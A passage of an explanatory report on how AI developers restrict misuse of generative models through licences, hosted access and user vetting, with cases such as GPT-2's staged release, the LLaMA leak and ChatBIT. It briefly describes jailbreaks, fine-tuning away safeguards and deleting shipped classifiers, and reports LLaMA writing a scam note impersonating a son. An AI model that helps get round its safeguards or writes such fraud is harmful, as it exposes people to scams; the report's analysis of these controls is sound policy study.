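# Use Restrictions, Non-Commercial Licences and User Vetting as Controls on Generative AI Risk

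## What AI developers can restrict: licences, terms of service and access

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Many of their abilities are dual use, meaning they can serve both protective and harmful purposes. A model that finds flaws in software can help engineers fix them or attackers exploit them. Developers try to limit the harm partly by shaping the model, for example by training it to refuse certain requests, and partly by restricting its users. They can forbid particular uses in writing, forbid commercial use, or give access only to people they have vetted. How well these measures work depends heavily on whether users have their own copy of the model or only send requests to someone else's computer.

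### Holding a copy and sending a request

A trained model is mainly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the model turns inputs into useful outputs, and they then largely determine its behaviour. GPT-2, a text model that the American company OpenAI built in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights. Weights are stored in ordinary computer files, so anyone with the files and a powerful enough computer can run or change the model.

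When a developer publishes those files, the model becomes an open-weight model, which anyone can download whatever its licence says about use. A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and users receive only its answers. People send requests through a website or an app, and other software sends them through an application programming interface (API).

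NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, names three consequences of publishing a model's weights. First, outsiders can customise the model, often by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than building a model from nothing, and it can add a neglected language or remove the safeguards. Second, the developer can no longer see what users do or take the model back. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could remove it. Third, users can run the model on their own machines, so a hospital does not have to send patient records to an outside firm, but a fraudster gets the same privacy.

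Hardware costs limit this somewhat. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 excluding servers, although users can often rent such machines instead. A small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 ran on a personal computer. Hosting a model does not give its developer complete control either. Users find jailbreaks, inputs that make a model answer as if some or all of its safeguards were absent. A rival can also copy a hosted model's abilities by training a new model on its answers, which the industry calls distillation.

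Much of the vocabulary for these arrangements comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). The paper treats a model both as information that people can copy and share and as a tool that they can use without owning it. Structured access means letting people use the model without giving them a copy. The developer controls how they use it and prevents them from escaping those controls by modifying the model or building their own version.

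Under an older approach, developers published some parts of a system and withheld others. Shevlane argues that no partial release can give users enough knowledge for good uses without also enabling harmful ones. Microsoft researchers tried to achieve this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not use the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

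### Three kinds of control

Counting licences, which Shevlane sets aside, a developer has three kinds of control: a legal promise from the user, a technical barrier and a limit on who gets access. To see how differently they work, suppose a model can copy a person's voice from a short recording, and a fraudster wants to phone an elderly woman in her grandson's voice and ask for money.

The legal promise is a use restriction, a written rule that forbids particular uses. It can appear in the licence that accompanies a model's weights or in the terms of service for a hosted model, where developers usually call the list of permitted and forbidden uses a usage policy. In this example, it forbids imitating anyone without consent, but a fraudster can accept the terms and do so anyway. Breaking the promise has legal consequences only if someone traces the call, identifies the caller and decides that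 a lawsuit is worth the cost, and a breach of contract is unlikely to worry a person who already risks more serious penalties for fraud. The restriction does give the developer clear grounds for closing the account, and honest companies can learn from it what they must not build.

A technical barrier acts at the moment of use. The developer of a hosted voice model can run a classifier, a separate AI system that flags or blocks requests or answers that appear harmful. If it flags a script in which a young man begs his grandmother for bail money, the developer can block the recording and suspend the account. The fraudster can rewrite the script or return under a new e-mail address, though each attempt takes some time. The classifier will also stop a radio dramatist who submits the same lines. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) points out that filters may be unable to tell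 consensual sexual images from non-consensual ones. Voices pose the same difficulty, because a cloned voice sounds the same whether or not the speaker agreed to its use.

A developer can vet applicants before letting them use a model. Applicants might have to give a name, an employer and a purpose, and the developer might verify their identity with a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a practice taken from banking. Such vetted access, which some companies call trusted access, can have several tiers, each with its own eligibility rules, permitted tasks and safeguards. A fraudster must then lie convincingly, steal an identity or buy access through someone who already has an account. Legitimate applicants, such as a speech therapist whose patient is losing her voice, have to wait for the same checks.

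A legal promise to follow use restrictions survives the download of model weights better than classifiers, account suspension or vetting do, but a fraudster cares about it least. The promise still binds him on paper when he runs the model on his own laptop. He can delete any classifier the developer shipped with the model, and there is no account to suspend. Vetting at the point of download checks only the first person to obtain the files, who may since have passed them on.

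### The range of release choices

Developers can choose levels of access between open and closed. Solaiman, who works at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, set out six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. A fully open release includes the training data, code and documentation as well as the weights. Solaiman treats gating as a separate decision that a developer can combine with either a hosted or a downloadable model.

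Use restrictions are easier to study when releases are sorted slightly differently, by who holds the weights and which controls can still act on them.

| Release choice | Who holds the weights | Controls that can act on users | Can the developer withdraw access? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer | All three, on its own staff | Yes | DeepMind's Gopher, at its announcement |
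| Vetted partners | The developer, or partners under an agreement | Gate and legal promise; technical barrier if hosted | Yes if hosted; otherwise only by contract | The full GPT-2 between May and November 2019 |
| General API access | The developer | Legal promise and technical barrier; a light gate at sign-up | Yes | GPT-3 from November 2021 |
| Gated download | Approved applicants | Gate, once; legal promise | No | Meta's first LLaMA model |
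| Download under a restrictive licence | Anyone | Legal promise | No | BLOOM, Stable Diffusion |
| Unrestricted download | Anyone | None beyond the general law | No | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

The largest step between rows, by far, is from API access to any sort of download, because the developer gives up the server on which it could monitor, block and revise. Shevlane describes protections for models that run on users' own hardware, such as encrypting the weights or making them so sensitive that fine-tuning ruins them, but calls the effort "an uphill struggle".

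Gated download is a fragile compromise. Solaiman considers it unreliable as a technical mechanism, because researchers share files and passwords within their circles, but counts it as a barrier to spread. LLaMA leaked in 2023, soon after Meta began sending it to approved researchers. Leaks can also disrupt a planned staged release. Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

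When a model can be downloaded under a restrictive licence, only the written terms restrict its use. BLOOM and Stable Diffusion were both released under a responsible AI licence (RAIL), which permits any use of a model except those it lists as forbidden. NTIA notes that such terms can be hard to enforce.

Closing a model also has drawbacks. Solaiman writes that outside researchers can audit an open system far more thoroughly than a closed one, and that closed systems leave decisions about a powerful technology to a few large companies. Shevlane accepts that structured access gives developers power, and proposes that governments or independent bodies regulate how developers use it.

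### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI tried much of this range in under three years, with two models. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, and mass-produced spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). OpenAI released a smaller version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8 per cent of the full size. It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, but argued that the delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to talk. The decision was contentious from the start, and a day later *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the machine-learning site fast.ai, considered the case for releasing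 the model.

In May OpenAI named its policy "staged release" and began to publish larger versions at intervals while sharing the largest with selected partners. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. It had four research partners and had drawn up a non-commercial legal agreement for sharing models between organisations. Partners at Cornell University found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*, after a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would.

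OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. By then, its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. But readers rated the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the next size down at 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger, and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak reassurance, because OpenAI could not directly see how people used the smaller versions on their own machines, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access, because each release gave out weights that anyone could modify. Holding back the larger versions was also a crude control, since the smaller ones were worse at everything, including beneficial uses.

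When OpenAI launched GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights and gave approved applicants access through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Sales would fund its research, safety and policy work. Few organisations could have run such large models themselves. Hosting the model also let the company respond to misuse, so an API felt "inherently safer" than a release it could never adjust. Both commercial and protective motives favoured this approach, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each mattered. Microsoft soon obtained an exclusive licence to the model, according to *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021), a report on the trade site Voicebot.

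At first, OpenAI strictly reviewed each application built on GPT-3 before it could go live, considering how open-ended the product was, who would use it and how its builder planned to deal with misuse. Tools that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject were much harder to get approved than narrow ones. Even so, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications ran on GPT-3 by March 2021, and together they produced 4.5 billion words a day.

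In November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waiting list for developers in the countries it served. OpenAI (2021) credited better safeguards, including a content filter and monitoring for misuse. These technical controls partly replaced the waiting list, but the company still used a broad rule where they were too imprecise. It banned adult content because its system could not reliably separate harmful from acceptable cases.

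OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing its API. Many had nothing to do with the political disinformation it had prepared for. Some were advertising dubious medical products, and others were acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of outputs because past propagandists wrote long articles, but it found in a trial that the cap made little difference to violations. Because users reached the model through the API, OpenAI could revise its rules in response. A developer that has already published a model's weights can change the terms for its next model, but copies of the old one keep circulating.

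OpenAI (2024) described how it worked with Microsoft to cut off state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. This is a developer's account of its own success, and OpenAI does not say what the hackers turned to next. But the mechanism is sound, because a company can shut out only users who depend on its servers. Had the weights been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware.

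### Four kinds of user

The users subject to these controls differ at least as much as the controls do. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a workshop with the software platform GitHub, separates deliberate misuse from reckless use, which stems from misguided or uninformed actions. Dividing users further by what they have to lose and what they can afford gives four types.

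Established companies are the easiest users to restrain with a written rule. They have reputations and assets to protect, and their lawyers read the licence, so a credible threat of losing access or ending up in court is usually enough to make them comply. They can also pass an identity check with little effort. However, they are often the users least likely to cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

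A careless deployer means no harm but has not thought hard about how its product could cause any. For example, a three-person firm might build voice cloning into a greeting-card app without reading the usage policy closely or asking whose voice a customer has uploaded. Default safeguards help here, as does a review like the one for GPT-3, which made builders explain before launch what would happen when somebody abused the product.

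The anonymous wrongdoer, like the fraudster in the earlier example, has no reputation to protect, few assets worth suing for and a false name, so promises do little to deter him. Classifiers, suspensions and identity checks make fraud harder for him, and he may give up if he has no easy substitute. If an open-weight model is good enough for his purpose, he can download it instead. Partnership on AI observes that platforms that distribute models enforce their rules through user logins, and so have more control over the people who upload models than over those who download them.

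The last type of user is a well-resourced criminal group or state. It can rent or buy the chips that the largest open-weight models require and ordinary people cannot afford, pay specialists to fine-tune away the safeguards, and set up plausible companies to pass vetting. Monitoring sometimes catches such users, as it caught the hackers whom OpenAI and Microsoft cut off, but losing an account may be only a minor setback for them. They may also try to steal the weights, which is why Shevlane lists strong cybersecurity among the basic requirements of structured access.

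## Model licences that forbid particular uses

Developers who release a model's weights usually write any use restrictions into the licence. Ordinary open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people do almost anything with a model as long as they keep the licence text and copyright notices. A responsible AI licence (RAIL) grants nearly the same freedom but forbids particular uses. BigScience (2022), an international collaboration of researchers, wrote an influential one in May of that year for BLOOM, its multilingual language model. In August it released OpenRAIL-M, which it described as almost the same text, for other developers to attach to their own models.

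### What the clauses do

OpenRAIL-M first grants the user a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" licence to copy, modify, publish and sublicense the model. It also licenses any patents the user would otherwise infringe, but this patent licence ends if the user sues anyone for patent infringement over the model. Nobody has to register or pay, and companies may build products on the model. BigScience claims no rights in the model's output, but the licence makes users accountable for it.

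These rights are subject to 13 use restrictions listed in an attachment. Some are broad, such as the bans on breaking any applicable law or exploiting minors, while others forbid a specific application, such as predicting that an individual will commit a crime. The restrictions apply to the original model and its derivatives, which include fine-tuned copies and any model trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly. Distillation therefore does not remove the restrictions, at least under the licence's terms.

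The flow-down clause requires anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, to include the same restrictions in their own agreement "as an enforceable provision". They must also provide a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed and require their own users to comply. They can otherwise set their own terms, including a price. Offering the model through an API counts as passing it on, so the clause also binds a company that keeps the weights on its own server and sells access.

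The licensor also reserves the right to "restrict (remotely or otherwise)" any use that breaks the licence and to update the model electronically. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. These powers would be strong over a hosted model, but a developer can rarely exercise them over a downloaded copy. The duty to update could cause problems for an honest researcher who needs an old version to repeat an experiment.

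The licence has no equally clear rule for ending the copyright grant. Its only express termination provision concerns patent lawsuits. A licensor who wanted to stop a user from copying the model after a forbidden use would have to argue in court that the user had lost the right to copy it.

### A ban on medical advice, from model to app

One entry in the OpenRAIL-M attachment forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". Suppose a university group takes a language model under this licence, fine-tunes it on Swahili health leaflets and uploads the result. The new version is a derivative, so the group may choose its own licence only if that licence repeats the ban.

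A small company then builds the fine-tuned model into a paid app for pharmacies and runs it on its own server. Although the company has never dealt with the original developer, it is offering a derivative as a hosted service, so it must obey the ban and include it in its terms of service. The app may translate a leaflet about ibuprofen. But if a customer asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets, answering would put the company in breach, even if a pharmacist checked the answer first, because the clause makes no exception for professional supervision.

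This depends on everyone in the chain passing the terms along. If the university group had labelled its version as MIT-licensed and left out the ban, the company would have had little reason to suspect that a ban existed.

### RAIL, OpenRAIL and the suffixes

*From RAIL to Open RAIL*, a 2022 paper by Danish Contractor and three co-authors, sets out the naming scheme. "RAIL" on its own means only that a licence restricts how people may use something. Such a licence can also limit the model to research or forbid modified versions. "OpenRAIL" means that people may reuse, modify and sell the model without paying a fee, provided they pass on the use restrictions. A suffix shows what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for an application, M for a model and S for source code. BLOOM's restrictions cover the model but not its source code, because BigScience had obtained that code under ordinary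 open-source terms.

Calling these licences "open" is contentious. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not approve licences that discriminate against fields of endeavour. A ban on medical advice does this, so an OpenRAIL model is not open source by the Initiative's definition, however freely people share it.

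### Four lists compared

The licences share vocabulary but differ in the uses they forbid. BLOOM's licence, reproduced in full in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, forbids impersonating others and forbids publishing generated text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. OpenRAIL-M narrowed the impersonation ban to impersonation without consent and gave deepfakes as an example.

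Stable Diffusion's licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), came out four days after OpenRAIL-M. It has 11 entries and omits the impersonation and disclosure clauses. The lack of an impersonation clause is surprising for an image model, since fake pictures of real people were an obvious misuse, though the licence's bans on harassment, defamation and harmful falsehoods would still cover many of them. A disclosure clause, however, would have required artists to put a notice on every generated picture they posted.

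None of these three lists mentions weapons or military use. Meta's terms for Llama 2, released in 2023, forbid both, along with other activities that risk death or bodily harm. An army that used a language model to plan supply convoys would therefore break Llama 2's terms but probably not BLOOM's. Meta also requires anyone who builds on the model to tell users about the system's known dangers. Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, has far fewer restrictions than Llama 2.

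McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, compared these lists systematically, using 77 clauses from seven licences, including those of BLOOM, Llama 2 and Falcon. Two of the researchers independently coded what each clause restricted, and the team grouped overlapping clauses into 22 distinct restrictions. Almost all the licences addressed discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, most addressed privacy, and only some addressed health care or military use. Nearly every clause was a flat prohibition, but a few had exceptions, for instance for medical uses under professional oversight or for imitating a person who had given informed consent.

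### Llama and the Chinese military

Llama's licence bans military use, but on 1 November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers who had adapted the model for that purpose. Some of them were from the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. They had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion weights on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue to create ChatBIT, a tool for gathering military intelligence and supporting operational decisions.

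Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and contrary to its acceptable use policy. It also played down the importance of a single outdated American model to a country investing heavily in its own AI. The paper does not establish whether the army ever put ChatBIT into service, so the military value of the breach remains unclear. But the researchers evidently felt safe publishing their work under their own names, and Meta had no account of theirs that it could close.

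A few days later Meta announced that US agencies working on defence and national security could use Llama, as could contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It soon extended the exception to several close allies. These organisations wanted permission because they intended to respect the licence, whereas the Chinese researchers had used the model without permission. The change also showed how much such a ban depends on the developer, which can waive it for whomever it likes.

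### Who adopted these licences

McDuff and colleagues also asked why developers choose such licences. They interviewed four AI researchers and developers for half an hour each. The interviewees had between 8 and 30 years of experience and had recently released language, code, robotics or computer-vision projects under such terms. All four wanted to share their work but worried about what people would do with it. Existing open-source licences did not fit their projects well. A roboticist, for example, wanted to forbid the destruction of people and property, a danger that matters more when software controls a machine.

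However, writing new terms was hard. One interviewee, a researcher and entrepreneur, called licensing "not our expertise". Another left an existing licence unmodified because users would struggle to tell variants apart. All four interviewees had chosen restrictive licences. Their answers can explain the appeal of these licences, but are not evidence that the restrictions changed anyone's behaviour.

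The licences spread quickly all the same. The team counted licence labels on Hugging Face and found that only 209 repositories had a RAIL licence in September 2022, about 1 per cent of those with any licence. By January 2024 the number had reached 41,700, or 24.0 per cent, second only to Apache 2.0 at 38.1 per cent. Another 3,566 repositories used the Llama 2 licence. Text-to-image models were the most common type because of Stable Diffusion. People who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion had to keep its restrictions, so much of the growth probably came from the flow-down clause rather than from thousands of separate decisions to restrict use. RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads.

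Later counts show more models under such terms but a smaller share of the total. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found 114,797 models under AI-specific licences in April 2025, a category that includes Llama's terms and the RAIL family. That is about two and a half times the combined RAIL and Llama 2 figure from January 2024, but the share fell from roughly 26 to 19 per cent. The categories do not match exactly, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

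Models under a licence with an acceptable use policy have also lost download share. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that, among the most popular models on Hugging Face, they fell from 14.5 per cent of downloads in 2023 to 9.7 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. The share under fully permissive licences rose by only one percentage point between 2023 and 2025, from 54.1 to 55.1 per cent, while models with no documented licence gained slightly.

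### The turn to MIT and Apache terms

Among the best-known open-weight models, permissive licences are now common. The main releases of 2025 divided as follows.

| Model (2025) | Developer | Licence | Forbidden uses in the licence terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta | Llama 4 Community License | Yes, through an acceptable use policy |
| Gemma 3 | Google | Gemma Terms of Use | Yes, through a prohibited use policy |
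| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | MIT | No |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 | No, but Alibaba publishes a separate usage policy |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Apache 2.0 | No, but OpenAI publishes a short separate policy |
| Mistral Small 3 | Mistral AI | Apache 2.0 | No |

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found that 61.4 per cent had permissive licences and only 21.2 per cent had an acceptable use policy, usually written into a custom licence such as Llama's. They list DeepSeek among the companies with their own restrictive licences. DeepSeek-V3 had such a licence when it came out in December 2024, but the company released R1 under the MIT licence the following month.

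Competition from China probably explains part of the change. Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese developers' share of downloads of new models overtook that of American developers in the year to August 2025. DeepSeek and Qwen alone accounted for 14 per cent. A developer choosing between two capable models has an obvious reason to take the one whose licence needs no legal review. Use restrictions can therefore apply to a smaller share of downloads even if every company that uses them keeps them.

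A separate usage policy is a weak substitute for terms in the licence. Qwen models made up 19.2 per cent of the January 2026 sample, and most were under Apache 2.0. Alibaba's usage policy appears on its website, but neither the licence nor the models' documentation refers to it. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use and lists everything people must do when they pass the work on. Chae and colleagues conclude that a list of forbidden uses therefore cannot legally be added. A Qwen user who ignored the policy could argue that Alibaba had already given permission in the licence.

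### What survives when people modify and re-upload a model

A flow-down clause works only if people copy the restrictions along with the model. Using records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared the licence labels of 320,065 pairs, each consisting of a model and a version derived from it. The labels differed in about 15 per cent of pairs. Where they differed, the derived model usually had looser terms, and Gemma's terms most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT. Google requires anyone who passes on a Gemma derivative to include a copy of its terms, so many of the relabelled Gemma derivatives probably break the agreement.

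AI-specific licences disappear far more often when developers build a model into an application. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) searched public code on GitHub and identified 136,375 repositories that ran a model from Hugging Face. When the model had an AI-specific licence, only 0.4 per cent of the repositories that used it carried a licence of the same kind. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with a narrower sample, put the figure at 4.2 per cent. Among the 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, 314 dropped its AI-specific label.

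These figures overstate the number of breaches because the researchers tracked licence labels and did not read the legal text. OpenRAIL-M lets a programmer put an application's own code under an MIT licence as long as the restrictions still govern the model inside it. A programmer who explained StarCoder's terms in the installation instructions could therefore comply and still count as having dropped the label. But someone who sees only "MIT" on the application's page gets no warning that the model inside has restrictions, and may build another product from the application.

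Carelessness seems a more likely cause than a wish to escape the restrictions, because people neglect undemanding licences too. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 95.8 per cent of models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD (another permissive licence) did not include the full licence text, which those licences require people to pass on. Even when a model did have the proper text and notice, only 5.75 per cent of applications preserved the notice. The 2025 study also tested a prototype tool, which found a compatible licence for 86.4 per cent of the conflicts between models and applications. Better tools could correct many labels, but they would not stop somebody from removing the restrictions deliberately.

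### Clear norms and vague clauses

Supporters can defend these licences even if some users disobey them, because a licence can show people what a model's developers consider dangerous or beyond its abilities. In the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, BLOOM's developers explain that they restricted some uses on ethical or legal grounds and others because of the model's technical limitations. The ban on medical advice can therefore be read partly as a warning that BLOOM makes mistakes.

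Written terms also help people refuse requests for forbidden uses. An engineer whose manager proposes using BLOOM to predict which asylum seekers will commit crimes can reply that the licence forbids it, which is easier than arguing about ethics. An employer can also cite the licence when turning down a client. Chae and colleagues suggest that sites such as Hugging Face could remove or restrict models that people repeatedly misuse, and a published list of forbidden uses would give them a rule to cite. These benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured how often they occur.

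*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), which drew on interviews, warns that responsible AI licences lack legal precedents and may give the developers who adopt them a "false sense of security" about what users are doing. In a blunter blog post, *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell asked whether AI developers wanted to fight abuse or "just not feel bad about enabling it".

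Unclear licence wording does the most harm to the users who least need restraining. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion page that BigScience opened, a researcher objected to the rule that users must disclose machine-generated text. The researcher worked on linguistic steganography, the practice of hiding a secret message inside ordinary-looking sentences. Disclosing that a machine wrote the sentences would invite the suspicion that the technique tries to avoid, so the clause affected the whole field. A spammer who floods a website with fake reviews would violate the same clause, but would be unlikely to read it or object to it.

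The ban on medical advice raises a similar problem. A hospital might want a model to draft explanations of blood tests for a doctor to correct. Its lawyers would have to decide whether a draft counts as "medical results interpretation", and the easiest solution would be to choose another model. Someone selling fake cures would use the model without seeking legal advice. Careful users also have to keep track of several sets of rules. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a technical study of language models, used models under four different sets of terms, and its licensing notes warn against applying one model family's obligations to another.

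McDuff and colleagues propose "standardized customization" as a remedy. Developers would start from a common set of restrictions and add others from a menu organised by subject, such as health or privacy. They designed a prototype licence generator like the one Creative Commons offers for creative works. As the developer ticks boxes, the generator displays the licence text and adds icons for the subjects covered. They also suggest software that would scan a project's components for conflicting terms, since some open-source licences do not allow anyone to add use restrictions. With standard wording, the hospital's lawyers would not have to interpret a new list for every model, and a standard exception for supervised medical use would let the hospital go ahead. But the developers would all have to agree on that wording, and many of the most popular models now have licences with no use restrictions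 to standardise.

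## Non-commercial and research-only licences

A developer can forbid commercial use of a model instead of listing harmful uses. The ban covers a harmless greeting-card app as well as a fraudulent one, so nobody has to judge whether a particular app is harmful. Developers have sometimes presented such terms as protection against misuse, but the terms also let them charge companies that can afford to pay.

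### Four kinds of limit

A research-only licence permits little beyond research. Meta released its first LLaMA model on these terms in 2023. A non-commercial licence also permits private use. Stability AI's Non-Commercial License, for example, permits research and any other purpose "not primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation", such as a hobby or testing the model.

Black Forest Labs, a start-up that builds image models, has a stricter licence. Its *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, the successor to the FLUX.1 [dev] licence, permits three kinds of use, provided the user receives no direct or indirect payment from them. Individuals may use the model for research, study or hobbies unconnected with a business or a job. Companies may test it and do non-commercial research outside production, and charities may use it for charitable purposes. The licence excludes anything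 that earns revenue, anything that interacts with or affects end users, and the training of other models for commercial use. The end-user exclusion rules out even free apps, so a charity that put a free picture-making tool on its website would breach the licence although its purpose was charitable.

Other licences allow commercial use up to a limit. In July 2024, Stability AI adopted a Community License that is free for people and organisations with annual revenue below $1 million (Stability AI, 2024). According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, the limit still applied in 2026 and counts revenue from any source, including sales unrelated to AI. Research use is free at any revenue, but commercial research requires registration.

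Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* instead requires a company to get a separate licence if its products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before Llama 4's release. The test applies only to that month, so a company that passes the limit later can keep using Llama 4. Another Stability AI licence set the limit at 100,000 monthly users or a million requests a month and applied it "at any time", so a product could outgrow its free licence.

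### Where commercial use begins

A limit on revenue or users is easier to apply than a definition of "commercial". The table shows how three of these licences treat some ordinary cases, assuming the licensee has fewer than 700 million users.

| Case | FLUX v2.1 | Stability Community License | Llama 4 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university spin-off tests a prototype internally | Free, outside production | Free below $1 million in revenue | Free |
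| The spin-off sells the product | Paid licence | Free below $1 million in revenue | Free |
| An artist or writer sells what the model produced | Unclear | Free below $1 million in revenue | Free |
| A company with $50 million in revenue uses the model for staff presentations | Paid licence | Probably a paid licence | Free |

A spin-off is a difficult case because its purpose changes over time. Suppose a doctoral student uses FLUX to make pictures of rare skin diseases and trains a diagnostic program on them. Her research is permitted. Two years later she founds a company to sell the program. The FLUX licence forbids using the pictures to train a model that competes with FLUX, and hers does not compete. But the licence's definition of non-commercial use also excludes training any other model for commercial use. Whether she broke the licence may depend on what she intended while she was a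 student, which an outsider would struggle to establish.

Version 2.1 of the FLUX licence contradicts itself on whether artists may sell their outputs. It lets people use outputs for any purpose, "including for commercial purposes", unless another clause expressly prohibits it. Another clause forbids commercial use of "any data produced by the FLUX Model", and the definition of non-commercial use rules out even indirect payment. Perhaps a hobbyist may sell a picture she happened to make, while an illustrator may not run the model to fill a paid commission, but the licence does not make that distinction. Version 1.1 had already caused confusion. In a discussion thread, *Licence v-1.1 removes “commercial outputs” line*, a user who wanted to use FLUX images in video editing for clients asked whether the change meant that freelancers now had to pay.

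The FLUX licence lets a company use the model internally for trials but not for production. A furniture maker, for example, may generate trial pictures for its catalogue but may not print them in it. ConductAtlas points out that Stability's terms leave some doubt about research done inside a company or shared between a company and a university. Llama's licence instead sets its limit by the number of people who use a company's products, whether or not those products contain Llama. A messaging company with 800 million users would therefore need Meta's permission even to sort its own staff's e-mail with the model.

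### LLaMA, from research licence to commercial release

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said it chose non-commercial terms "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It would grant access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. Meta's argument for sharing the model was that few researchers could afford to train or run large language models, which had slowed work on bias, toxic output and misinformation.

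The weights stayed within that group for about a week. Then a user of the anonymous forum 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the full set, and copies soon appeared on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Someone also asked Meta, through its GitHub page, to add the link there. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

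Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meta then tried to remove copies. In a March notice to GitHub, Meta (2023) asserted copyright in LLaMA and objected to a repository called llama-dl. Hugging Face received a similar request. In *Legal issue(s)*, staff member osanseviero announced that the site was investigating and invited Meta and the repository's owner to comment, publicly if possible. Meta's licence was little help against people who got the model from 4chan, since they had never agreed to it.

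The notices could remove a web page but not the copies on people's computers, and enthusiasts were quickly reducing the hardware the model needed. Mondaq describes users running the largest version on a single Nvidia A100 chip and the 13-billion-weight version on a MacBook. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, said in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all". The general public still had no authorised access, but malicious people could find the model if they looked for it.

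In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and whether it had considered an API instead. They also reported that LLaMA wrote a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT had refused to write. The misuse they could cite by then was mild. People had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations with matches, and Stanford researchers had withdrawn Alpaca, a chatbot built from it, after it gave false and troubling answers. The senators expected spam and cybercrime to follow but cited no cases involving LLaMA.

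Meta dropped the commercial ban in July, when it released Llama 2 free for research and business. It had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model (Meta, 2023), too many to review carefully case by case. The company now argued that wide access was safer, because many outside developers could find faults and help fix them. It relied on adversarial testing, a guide for developers and a list of forbidden uses. Meta did not mention the leak in its announcement. The leak must have made the old arrangement harder to defend, but Meta also had commercial reasons to change course.

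### What a commercial ban can prevent

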